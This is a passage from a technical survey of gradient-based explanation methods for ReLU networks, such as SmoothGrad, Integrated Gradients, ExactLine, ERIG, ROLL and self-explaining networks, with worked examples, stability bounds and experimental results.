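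The theorem shows that, at the finite scale of the chosen noise, SmoothGrad's coefficients predict the noise's effect with the smallest average squared error of any set of coefficients. In the worked example at $(1, 0.9)$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the average coefficient of $x_2$ is 5.05. For changes of 0.2 in that feature, the most accurate coefficient was 5, while the gradient gave 6.

### How fast the average can change

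Averaging also limits how quickly the explanation can change. Let $G$ be the network's largest gradient norm. Agarwal and colleagues state that when the input moves a distance $d$, the average gradient changes by at most $Gd/(2\sigma)$. This bound is correctly proportional to $1/\sigma$, but its constant of $1/2$ is too small.

A network with two ReLU units shows this:

$$f(x) = G\max(0, x) + G\max(0, -x) = G|x|.$$

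Its slope is $G$ to the right of zero and $-G$ to the left. The average slope is $G$ times the probability that a noisy copy is positive, minus $G$ times the probability that it is negative:

$$f_\sigma'(x) = G\left(2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1\right).$$

This average rises smoothly from $-G$ to $G$. It changes fastest at zero, where its rate of change is

$$\frac{2G}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma} \approx 0.80\,\frac{G}{\sigma},$$

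well above the stated maximum of $0.50\,G/\sigma$.

The slip is in the appendix. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the noisy copies of two inputs a distance $d$ apart. The two average gradients differ by at most $G\int|p-q|$. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality as if this integral were the total variation distance, which is half the integral. The resulting constant is therefore too small by a factor of 2 and should be $G/\sigma$. For two normal distributions, bounding the integral directly by $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,d/\sigma$ gives the sharper constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma$. The example $G|x|$ reaches it, so no smaller constant works for all networks.

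With the correction, doubling the noise width still halves the maximum rate of change, and the number of features still does not appear in the bound. In the worked example, $G = 6.32$, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the average gradient changes by at most 50 per unit of distance. The inputs $(0.999, 1)$ and $(1.001, 1)$ are 0.002 apart, so their average gradients differ by at most 0.10, while their ordinary gradients differ by 5.66.

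### Choosing the noise width and the number of copies

The bound applies to the exact average, but SmoothGrad uses a limited number of noisy copies, so it has a sampling error as well as an error from choosing an unsuitable scale. The table shows both for the worked example at $(1, 0.9)$, where the sampling error is the typical error in the coefficient of $x_1$.

| Noise width $\sigma$ | Average gradient | Sampling error with 50 copies |
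|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $(-2,\ 6)$ | $0$ |
| $0.05$ | $(-1.64,\ 5.69)$ | $0.16$ |
| $0.1$ | $(-0.72,\ 5.05)$ | $0.24$ |
| $0.2$ | $(0.13,\ 4.43)$ | $0.25$ |

The coefficient of $x_1$ changes sign between widths of 0.1 and 0.2, so a statement such as "raising $x_1$ lowers the output" needs to specify the neighbourhood width. At a width of 0.2, sampling error would also give the wrong sign in about three runs out of ten.

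Each error can be detected by a different check. If there are too few copies, rerunning SmoothGrad with new noise gives a different result, and on an image the difference looks like speckle. Using four times as many copies halves this error. If the noise is too narrow, repeated runs agree, but the explanation still changes sharply between neighbouring inputs. If the noise is too wide, the explanation is stable across runs and neighbouring inputs but poorly predicts how the output responds to small changes in the input, and more copies don't help.

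It is therefore best to choose the width first, based on the size of change the reader cares about, and then add copies until repeated runs agree. The number of copies needed grows only slowly with the number of features, as the earlier sample bounds show.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the two requirements can conflict. In their bankruptcy data, the explanations of neighbouring inputs became stable with fewer copies when the noise was narrower, but narrower noise also weakens the bound on the exact average. Fewer copies were probably enough because gradients vary less within a smaller neighbourhood, so a small sample estimates their average more accurately.

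For images, many people use the original recommendation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses noise of 10% of the pixel range and 50 copies, as do Myana and colleagues. On a scale of 256 grey levels, that is about 25 levels per pixel, which is easy to see. The linear prediction for ResNet-50 typically failed at 0.15 levels, so the averaged gradient describes the network at a scale more than a hundred times larger. The noisy copies also don't look like ordinary photographs, so the average partly reflects how the network handles grainy pictures.

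### Averaging along a line

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the gradient along the line from a reference input $x'$ and scales each entry by the change in that feature:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)d\alpha.$$

By the chain rule, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so no intercept is left over. A feature with the same value in both inputs always gets zero attribution, so black pixels get none when the reference is black.

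In the worked example, take the reference $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 0.9)$. The unit $z_1$ switches on at $\alpha = 10/19$, when $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 1. The gradient is $(-4, 4)$ before that point and $(-2, 6)$ after it, so the average is

$$\tfrac{10}{19}(-4, 4) + \tfrac{9}{19}(-2, 6) \approx (-3.05,\ 4.95).$$

Multiplying by the feature changes, 1 and 0.9, gives attributions of $-3.05$ and $4.45$. They add up to 1.4, the rise in the output from 1 to 2.4.

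Averaging along a line does not guarantee stability, because the whole line can run beside a boundary. With the same reference, consider two inputs close to $(1, 1)$, on opposite sides of the boundary $x_1 = x_2$. The average gradient is $(-3, 5)$ if $x_1$ is slightly larger than $x_2$ all along the line, and $(1, 1)$ if it is slightly smaller. These averages are 5.66 apart, the same distance as between the ordinary gradients. This can happen whenever a boundary passes through the reference. If the first layer has no biases, all its boundaries pass through a black image.

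### Computing the line integral exactly

People usually estimate the integral by sampling the gradient at evenly spaced points. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to compute it exactly for a piecewise linear network, using an algorithm called ExactLine.

Along a straight line, each first-layer unit's value before ReLU changes at a constant rate. If it goes from $q$ at the start to $r$ at the end, it crosses zero at the fraction

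$$\alpha = \frac{-q}{r - q},$$

provided this lies between 0 and 1. ExactLine cuts the line at all these points. On each piece, the first layer's output changes at a constant rate, so the algorithm can find the second layer's crossings in the same way, and so on through the network. In the worked example, $z_1$ goes from $-1$ to $0.9$, which gives the crossing at $1/1.9 = 10/19$. No second-layer unit crosses zero, so there are two pieces.

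The gradient is constant on each piece, so ExactLine evaluates it at the midpoint, multiplies it by the change in the features across the piece, and adds up the results. The sum is exact for a logit, apart from rounding, but not for a probability, because softmax is not piecewise linear.

Dividing a line into pieces where the network is linear is much easier than dividing the whole input space. If the number of layers is fixed, the maximum number of pieces on the line grows only polynomially with their width. The algorithm often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but over an hour on large ImageNet networks because of their very large max-pooling layers.

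Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to measure the error of ordinary sampling on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They followed the usual advice to take enough samples for the attributions to add up to roughly $f(x) - f(x')$. The average relative errors were still 25%, 24% and 45%. The sum is a weak test because errors in the 3,072 attributions for a CIFAR-10 image can cancel.

They then counted how many samples it took to get within 5% of the exact answer and stay there for up to five more samples. The usual rule samples the start of each interval, another samples the end, and the trapezoidal rule averages the two. The average sample counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

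| Network | Pieces in the exact calculation | Start of interval | End of interval | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The trapezoidal rule is the better default. It uses almost the same points as the other two, except that it gives half weight to each end of the line. But because the gradient jumps along the line, the rule did worse on some images for every network. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend computing exact values for a test set where possible and using them to choose the number of samples. Where that takes too long, one can double the number until the individual attributions stop changing.

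### Guaranteeing which features stay on top

The most important features can change even when there is a bound on how fast the coefficients change. Levine and colleagues modified SmoothGrad to guarantee that these features stay the same. For each noisy copy, Sparsified SmoothGrad assigns a 1 to the features with the largest absolute gradients, a chosen fraction of the total, and a 0 to the rest. A feature's average is then the share of copies in which it received a 1.

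If the input moves by a Euclidean distance of at most $\rho$, a feature with share $h$ will stay above every feature whose original share is no more than

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\rho = \sigma/4$, a feature that ranked near the top in 90% of copies stays above every feature that ranked there in less than 78%. Comparing pairs of features in this way gives a lower bound on the overlap between the top features before and after any such change. The guarantee holds for any classifier, piecewise linear or not.

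The method requires many more copies than usual. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 95% confidence, 50 copies leave an uncertainty of 0.395 in each share, so the method can guarantee the order of two features only if their shares differ by at least 0.79. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the uncertainty to 0.031.

A version of SmoothGrad that rescales each gradient map to between 0 and 1 gave no useful guarantee, even with 8,192 copies. A few very large entries probably set the scale and push all the others close to zero. In a related version, capping the top 1% of entries at 1 gave guarantees nearly as strong as those of the sparsified method, which supports this explanation.

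The guarantees cover only small changes. One experiment used $\rho = 0.03$ with pixel values from 0 to 1, which amounts to 0.02 grey levels per colour value if the change is spread evenly over the whole image. Sparsified SmoothGrad also discards the signs and sizes of the coefficients, so a reader cannot use its scores to predict a change in the output.

### Entropy-regularised weights

ERIG, the variant of Integrated Gradients that Myana and colleagues proposed, follows the same line in small steps. At each step, it divides the change in output among the features according to the weights

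$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative for feature $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. These are the most even weights that still give a required emphasis to large squared derivatives, with evenness measured by entropy. They add up to 1, so the attributions again add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

ERIG's attributions are not coefficients, however. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0.9)$ in the worked example, the output first falls by 0.21 and then rises by 1.61. At the recommended temperature of 3, ERIG attributes $-0.11$ to $x_1$ and $1.51$ to $x_2$. At a temperature of 100, it attributes $0.57$ and $0.83$. Integrated Gradients gave $x_1$ an attribution of $-3.05$, because raising $x_1$ lowers the output everywhere on this line. ERIG can give $x_1$ a positive score because squaring removes the sign of the derivative.

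Myana and colleagues tested ERIG on six ImageNet classifiers and five pet-breed classifiers. The table gives two of the results for ResNet-101. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels are added in order of importance, and the overlap score compares the highlighted area with the object's outline. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Method | Insertion score | Overlap with object |
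|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 |

SmoothGrad matched the objects better than Integrated Gradients on all six ImageNet networks, but it had the lowest insertion score on each. The insertion test makes large changes to the image, which suits methods that compare the image with a distant reference. ERIG ranked pixels about as well as the strongest competing method, with an average lead of only 0.44% on ImageNet. It took about 25% longer per step than Integrated Gradients.

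ERIG's clearest advantage was stability. Averaged over the ImageNet networks and measures, it was about 55 times as stable as the next-best method, and on the pet photographs about 38 times. Much of this advantage comes from its small attributions, as the relative measure showed earlier. By that measure, ERIG was the least stable of the six methods on one pet classifier, a vision transformer.

The ranking tests cannot detect the loss of contrast that a high temperature causes, because they use only the order of the pixels, and even tiny differences in weight preserve that order. Myana and colleagues themselves warn that stability and low noise do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

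Their proof that a higher temperature limits changes in the weights assumes that the gradient has no jumps. For ReLU networks, they apply it to the blurred network $f_\sigma$, so the guarantee does not directly cover the network that makes the predictions.

### Explaining a different function

SmoothGrad also has that limitation, because its coefficients are those of the blurred network. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore propose making the network itself smoother, so that its ordinary gradient needs no averaging.

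To measure how grainy a map is, they replace each gradient entry by its rank and split the map into spatial waves with a Fourier transform. Slow waves correspond to broad patches and fast ones to differences between neighbouring pixels. With $S(\omega)$ as the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$, their statistic is the average frequency,

$$\text{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

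They compared a ReLU network with one that used softplus at a sharpness of $\beta = 0.9$. This is a very soft activation, which outputs 0.77 at an input of 0, where ReLU outputs 0. Both were plain convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class photograph dataset. The values below are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

| Explanation | ReLU network | Softplus network |
|---|---|---|
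| Gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 |

SmoothGrad reduced the graininess of the ReLU network's maps from 0.390 to 0.286. The softplus network's plain gradient was smoother still, at 0.202, and SmoothGrad barely changed it. This plain gradient was also the gradient of the network in use.

Softer networks are less accurate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at 60% validation accuracy to compare networks of similar accuracy. When they trained for longer, the link between softness and smoother maps became less clear. The smoother gradient is faithful to the softer network, but it does not explain the predictions of an existing ReLU network.

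They also define an "explanation gap" between a smoothed explanation and the original as the squared difference between the two gradients, summed over the data. In practice, they measure the difference between the two average frequencies, which is 0.104 for SmoothGrad on the ReLU network. This compares only one number per map, so a large gap shows that the maps differ, but two very different maps can also have no gap. Reversing the sign of every coefficient leaves the average frequency unchanged, and moving the highlighted area from a dog to the grass beside it can do the same. Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007, although it averages over a line that starts far from the photograph. On a vision transformer with ReLU, SmoothGrad's gap rounded to 0.000, which does not show that its maps matched the gradient.

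Critics are right that an average is not the network's gradient. But the gradient describes only changes within one linear region, and someone who asks what happens when income rises by £1,000 is asking about a change that may leave that region. The least-squares theorem shows that SmoothGrad gives the best linear approximation to the network for changes of the chosen size. It is a sound explanation if the reader knows that size and how well the linear model fits.

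The noisy copies provide the information needed to check the fit, as long as one records their outputs as well as their gradients. If the average output is far from the output at the original input, the blurred network makes a different prediction there. The share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var}\left[f(x + \varepsilon)\right]},$$

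where $w$ is the exact average gradient. It is 100% if the network is linear over the whole neighbourhood. For $G|x|$ at zero it is 0%, because the slopes on the two sides cancel and SmoothGrad gives the feature a coefficient of zero, even though moving it in either direction raises the output.

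## Training networks to have stable gradients

SmoothGrad gives stable coefficients for a blurred version of the network. Making the plain gradient stable requires changing the network itself, either by using a softer activation function or by training it differently. Ordinary training losses don't limit the input gradient, which is why Myana and colleagues describe its irregularity as "baked in by training". Lee and colleagues add a term to the loss that widens the linear regions around the training data, a method they call ROLL, short for robust local linearity.

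### From the margin to a training loss

An input's Euclidean margin is the smallest value of $|z_j| / \lVert g_j \rVert$ over the hidden units, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the unit's value $z_j$. The most direct approach is to reward a large margin at every training input. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss for one input and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the margin, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} - \lambda \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert g_j \rVert_2}.$$

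The extra term is hard to optimise because only the unit with the nearest boundary affects it, so each training step corrects one boundary per input. The ratio also grows without limit as the gradients shrink towards zero, so the loss can keep falling while the predictions get no better.

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling the units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, leaves the network's output unchanged because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. Both $|z_j|$ and $\lVert g_j \rVert$ are multiplied by $c$, so the margin stays the same. If no unit is exactly at zero for any training input, one can scale every unit until $|z_j| \ge 1$ throughout the training data, so requiring this rules out no useful network.

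Suppose the point $(1, 0.9)$ in the worked example is the only training input. At this point, $z_2 = 0.1$ and its gradient is $(1, -1)$. Scaling the unit by 10 changes the value to 1 and the gradient to $(10, -10)$, which has length 14.1. The distance to the boundary is still $1/14.1 = 0.071$.

Once $|z_j| \ge 1$, every boundary is at least $1/\lVert g_j \rVert$ away, so smaller gradients guarantee a larger margin. Lee and colleagues replace the reciprocal with the squared norm $\lVert g_j \rVert^2$, which is smoother and cannot run off to infinity as the gradients shrink. They also soften the requirement $|z_j| \ge 1$ into a hinge penalty, which is zero for a unit that meets the requirement and grows steadily as the unit approaches its switching point. The loss becomes

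$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \max_j \left[ \lVert g_j \rVert_2^2 + C \max(0, 1 - |z_j|) \right],$$

where $C$ sets the weight of the hinge.

The maximum still selects a single unit, which may not be the one with the nearest boundary. With $C = 1$ and the original scaling, the bracket at $(1, 0.9)$ is 2.1 for $z_1$, 2.9 for $z_2$, 10 for $u_1$ and 4.8 for $u_2$. The loss would therefore act on $u_1$, although the boundary of $z_2$ is much nearer. After rescaling every unit to $|z_j| = 1$, the terms are 2.5, 200, 6.9 and 100, so the maximum correctly selects $z_2$. However, the network has to learn such a scaling during training.

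The final version averages the bracket over a set $I$ of units with the largest terms:

$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{|I|} \sum_{j \in I} \left[ \lVert g_j \rVert_2^2 + C \max(0, 1 - |z_j|) \right].$$

The set can include every unit, which removes the need to sort them and allows the fast estimate from a few random features. The gradients of later units are built from those of earlier ones, so reducing one gradient tends to reduce many others, which also helps. On MNIST, Lee and colleagues found that using more units made the results less sensitive to $\lambda$ and $C$.

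### The likeness to a support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two labelled classes with the widest possible gap. For a boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$ and labels $y$ of $1$ or $-1$, it minimises

$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + C \sum \max\left(0, 1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\right).$$

The term for a hidden unit in ROLL has the same form, with $g_j$ in place of $w$ and $|z_j|$ in place of $y(w \cdot x + b)$. It uses the absolute value because a hidden unit has no labels, so an input may lie on either side of the unit's boundary as long as it is far enough away. This makes ROLL closer to a transductive support vector machine, a variant that also uses unlabelled data and is trained to place the boundary in gaps between the points.

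In a small experiment with two input features, directly rewarding the margin widened the regions around the training points. The relaxed loss widened regions across the whole plane and gave a smoother decision boundary, with a central region where the gradient was zero.

### Digits and speech

Lee and colleagues trained the four-layer MNIST network with ROLL and chose the settings that gave the largest median margin on validation images, once at the same accuracy as ordinary training and once at an accuracy one percentage point lower. They did the same for the recurrent network that identifies speakers from Japanese vowels.

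| Task | Training | Accuracy | Median $\ell_1$ margin | Median Euclidean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ordinary | 98% | 0.0053 | 0.0006 |
| Digits | ROLL | 98% | 0.0530 | 0.0092 |
| Digits | stronger ROLL | 97% | 0.1593 | 0.0297 |
| Speech | ordinary | 98% | 0.00018 | 0.00006 |
| Speech | ROLL | 98% | 0.00056 | 0.00021 |
| Speech | stronger ROLL | 97% | 0.00290 | 0.00125 |

For the median digit, the most sensitive pixel could now change by 13 grey levels before the input left its region, compared with 1.4 under ordinary training. At 97% accuracy, it could change by about 40 grey levels. Scaling down the units cannot by itself produce these gains, because rescaling a unit does not change the input's distance from that unit's boundary.

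The regions were still too small for most images to share explanations. A network with 98% accuracy had 9,986 different linear models for the 10,000 test digits, and one with 97% accuracy had 8,523. In the less accurate network, some regions contained similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7. The network could still classify both correctly, since one linear model can give two inputs different labels.

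The speech results are weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on the test recordings, as the dataset has no validation recordings. They say the figures should count as validation results.

### A test on photographs

Their largest experiment used Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. They took an 18-layer residual network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its max-pooling with average pooling, and trained it for 20 more epochs with or without ROLL. Since computing exact margins was impractical at this size, they measured how much the gradient of the correct class's logit changed when each pixel value moved by up to 8/256. They defined the distortion as the sum of the absolute changes in all 268,203 coefficients of the gradient.

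They searched for the largest distortion with a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error method that doesn't need second derivatives. The algorithm starts with 4,800 randomly altered copies of the photograph. In each round, it computes the gradient at every copy, keeps the quarter with the greatest distortion, and replaces the others with mixtures $\alpha c + (1 - \alpha)c'$ of two survivors $c$ and $c'$, where $\alpha$ is a random number between $-0.25$ and $1.25$. It moves any values outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. After 30 rounds, it returns the copy with the greatest distortion.

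Lee and colleagues ran the search on 1,024 test photographs and also averaged the distortion over 8,000 random copies of each.

| | Ordinary training | ROLL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 80.8% | |
| Average distortion, median photograph | 777 | 732 | 6% |
| Worst distortion found, median photograph | 1,118 | 1,047 | 6% |
| Worst distortion found, 75th percentile | 1,478 | 1,368 | 7% |
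| Worst distortion found, any photograph | 5,474 | 3,883 | 29% |

The altered copies changed the predicted label for only about 40 of the photographs with either network.

Even the worst distortions in the table are probably underestimates. The algorithm had no mutation step, so apart from the clipping, every later copy was a mixture of the first 4,800, and most of the 268,203 directions were left unexplored. The measure also depends on the size of the gradients. If ROLL had made every coefficient 6% smaller, the median distortion would have fallen by 6%, even though the gradients would have been no more stable relative to their size.

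### Why the improvement was so much smaller

One experiment measured the margin, which ends at the first boundary, and the other measured the distortion, which covers every boundary within a fixed distance. A random change of up to 8/256 per value moves a Caltech photograph by a Euclidean distance of about 9. At least half of the photographs tested on ResNet-50 had margins below 0.01. If the Caltech margins were similar, regions ten times wider would still end far short of 9. ROLL may therefore have widened the regions considerably without much effect on the distortion.

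When a unit switches, the gradient jumps by $|c_j| \lVert g_j \rVert$, where $c_j$ is the output's sensitivity to the unit. ROLL penalises $\lVert g_j \rVert$ but not $c_j$, so training can shrink $\lVert g_j \rVert$ and enlarge $|c_j|$. The boundaries may then be further away while the jumps remain as large as before.

The need to preserve accuracy also limited the strength of the penalty. The MNIST networks could be trained with $\lambda = 2$, but on Caltech-256 the largest value that did not clearly reduce validation accuracy was 0.001. These values are not directly comparable because the networks have gradients of different sizes. The Caltech network also started with weights from ordinary training, so ROLL had to rearrange existing boundaries in 20 epochs. Training from scratch might have worked better, but no experiment tested this.

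### Moving the decision boundary as well

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, also widened linear regions, but to prove that small input changes could not alter a classifier's decision. Their method uses two distances from each input: $d_B$, the margin, and $d_D$, the distance at which the local linear model would change its decision. If $d_B$ is smaller, no change shorter than $d_B$ can alter the class. If $d_D$ is smaller, it is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

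The worked example becomes a classifier if class B's logit is fixed at 0. At $(1, 0.9)$ the logit of A is 2.4 and its gradient has length 6.32, so $d_D = 2.4/6.32 = 0.38$. The margin is smaller, at 0.071, so the guarantee covers only changes up to that size.

The training loss includes a penalty for each distance that falls below a chosen target, $\gamma_B$ or $\gamma_D$:

$$\max\left(0, 1 - \frac{d_B}{\gamma_B}\right) + \max\left(0, 1 - \frac{d_D}{\gamma_D}\right).$$

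For a wrongly classified input, $d_D$ counts as negative, so the penalty still applies. In practice, Croce and colleagues average over several of the nearest boundaries and use fewer of them as training proceeds.

The best result for explanations came from a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained to recognise German traffic signs. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty raised the share of test images for which $d_D$ was the smaller distance from 1.1% to 99.97%, and the test error fell slightly, from 12.3% to 11.2%. For nearly every image, the linear model was exact all the way to the nearest change of decision, so its coefficients could be used to calculate the smallest change to the image that would make the network classify it as a different sign.

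The share was much lower for other networks. On FashionMNIST it rose from 0.4% to 11% for the same architecture, and for convolutional networks it stayed below 0.1% on all three datasets tested. Training for provable robustness also made a convolutional network much less accurate on CIFAR-10. The version for $\ell_\infty$ changes raised its test error from 24.6% to 34.6%, and the Euclidean version raised it from 23.3% to 40.9%.

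Both penalties are necessary. When Croce and colleagues dropped the one for region boundaries, the average distance they could certify for a ten-layer traffic-sign network fell from 0.64 to 0.12, with similar test error. Wide regions also make a network easier to check. An exact solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 digits with an ordinary network, and for 35 to 79 minutes with networks trained this way, because fewer units could switch near each input.

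### Networks that output their own coefficients

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, build the explanation into the architecture. Their network computes

$$f(x) = \theta(x) \cdot h(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is a short list of concepts and $\theta(x)$ is a list of coefficients, which a second part of the network computes afresh for each input. The concepts can be the raw features or a few higher-level properties that the network learns, such as diagonal strokes in a digit. People see each learned concept through the training images that activate it most strongly.

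The contributions $\theta_i h_i$ always add up to the output, but this does not make $\theta$ a reliable set of coefficients. With one raw feature and $\theta(x) = x$, the network computes $x^2$. At $x = 3$ it reports a coefficient of 3, while the true slope is 6. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise the difference

$$\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \rVert,$$

where $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the features. The penalty is small when the output responds to the concepts as the coefficients say it should. If $\theta$ and $h$ are both ReLU networks, their product is piecewise quadratic, so the linear model is only approximate even within a region.

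The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-justice risk scores, a self-explaining network reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. The penalty also made the network's explanations more consistent for two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.6%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a regularised network of that size.

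Self-explaining networks had much lower local Lipschitz estimates than LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods they were compared with. But for these networks, the estimate divides the change in $\theta$ by the change in the concepts, not by the change in the input, so a network could have a low estimate even if its concepts change wildly with the input.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They searched for altered digits that kept their predicted label but had the concept values of a different digit. In one case, the concepts for an altered 9 came close to those for a 2, while the coefficients hardly changed. They also attacked a network that classifies images by their distance from learned prototypes. Its coefficients are fixed, so its Lipschitz estimate is exactly zero, but the nearest prototype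 to an altered 2 was a 0.

The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is about 77 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attack is weak evidence about whether invisible changes would work. It does show that stable coefficients are not enough when the concepts they multiply can change. Zheng and colleagues suggest applying a stability penalty or adversarial training to the concepts too.

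Researchers have since tried many other kinds of built-in explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts them into five groups, based on attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes and rules.

### Fitting a linear model during training

A network can also learn to be nearly linear over a neighbourhood that the user chooses. *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) treats training as a cooperative game between a predictor and a set of simple models called witnesses. Each witness fits the predictor's outputs in the neighbourhood of one training input. The predictor then learns to reduce its prediction error plus $\lambda$ times its deviation from the witnesses, and the two steps alternate. The method needs no derivatives with respect to the input and works for any network, including those that are not piecewise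 linear.

The neighbourhood must contain at least $d + 1$ points, where $d$ is the number of coefficients in the linear witness. With only $d$ points, the witness can generally match them all perfectly, so the deviation is zero and the penalty has no effect. A short list of features needs few points, but the raw pixels of a large photograph need too many for this to be practical.

Lee, Jin and colleagues tested linear witnesses on vibration recordings from machine bearings. A recurrent network took 80 measurements as input and forecast the next 20, while each witness predicted the next measurement from the previous two. The table shows three points on the trade-off, and its last column shows how much the witness's coefficients changed from one moment to the next.

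| Penalty | Forecast error | Deviation from witness | Change in coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.081 | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Weak | 0.081 | 0.042 | 0.072 |
| Strong | 0.093 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

The weak penalty reduced the forecast error very slightly but did little to steady the explanation. The strong penalty made the coefficients about six times steadier but raised the error by 14%.

A fixed limit on the deviation can hurt a predictor's performance more than a penalty does. On a task of predicting whether molecules are toxic, with small decision trees as witnesses, the penalty raised the predictor's score from 0.815 to 0.826, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Requiring every neighbourhood to stay within a fixed deviation lowered the score to 0.744.

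This approach has an advantage over widening regions for someone who knows what size of change matters, because it makes the network close to linear at that scale even if the neighbourhood contains many small regions. The witness is the explanation, and the reader can judge how far to trust it by how much it deviates from the network.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to make a network's predictions stable. For each batch of training images, it searches for small changes to the images that increase the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. It doesn't directly limit how fast the gradient changes, but researchers noticed that networks trained this way have gradient maps that look cleaner and more like the original image.

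Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the resemblance with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert\, |\cos\delta|,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. For an image of a given length, a more robust classifier must therefore have a gradient that points more nearly along the image, or directly against it. They call the left-hand side the alignment.

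The same holds for a ReLU network without biases, if one measures the distance with the local linear model and takes the difference between the predicted class's logit and that of the class whose decision boundary is nearest by this measure. That class need not have the second-highest logit. With biases, the intercept loosens the connection. If the logit difference has gradient $g$ and intercept $b$, then

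$$d_D \le \frac{|g \cdot x|}{\lVert g \rVert} + \frac{|b|}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

To test the theory, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with penalties of varying strength on the squared gradient of the loss, which makes networks more robust. On ImageNet, the median alignment of a ResNet-50 rose with its median robustness, but within any one network, an image's alignment had no visible relation to its robustness. On MNIST, the two were related across individual images, but the median alignment stopped rising in the most robust networks. The theory thus explains the average appearance of the maps better than the appearance of any particular map. The experiments used a gradient penalty, so they support the claim about adversarial training only indirectly.

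Alignment also compares a gradient only with the image it was computed from, whereas a regression reading depends on how the gradient compares with those at neighbouring inputs. A map that resembles the image may look convincing for the same reason that an edge detector's output does.

Networks can also be trained directly to have clean-looking gradients. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks to match gradient maps from an adversarially trained network, and the new networks became more robust. This suggests that clean gradients and robustness are linked in both directions. However, the target maps may have transferred some of the original network's robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the target maps with SmoothGrad improved robustness further, which simple copying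 would not explain.

### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues tried to keep the cleaner maps without the loss of output stability they had found in adversarially trained networks. After the first convolutional or residual block, they inserted a block that blurs each internal feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals. These operations are all linear, so a piecewise linear network stays piecewise linear and its gradient is still exact.

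They tested the block on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and the ten-class Imagenette photographs. In a separate study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for 20 images from the first two datasets, without knowing which network had produced each map. The students scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision, and on whether it made them trust the classification.

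| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FashionMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability, FashionMNIST (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
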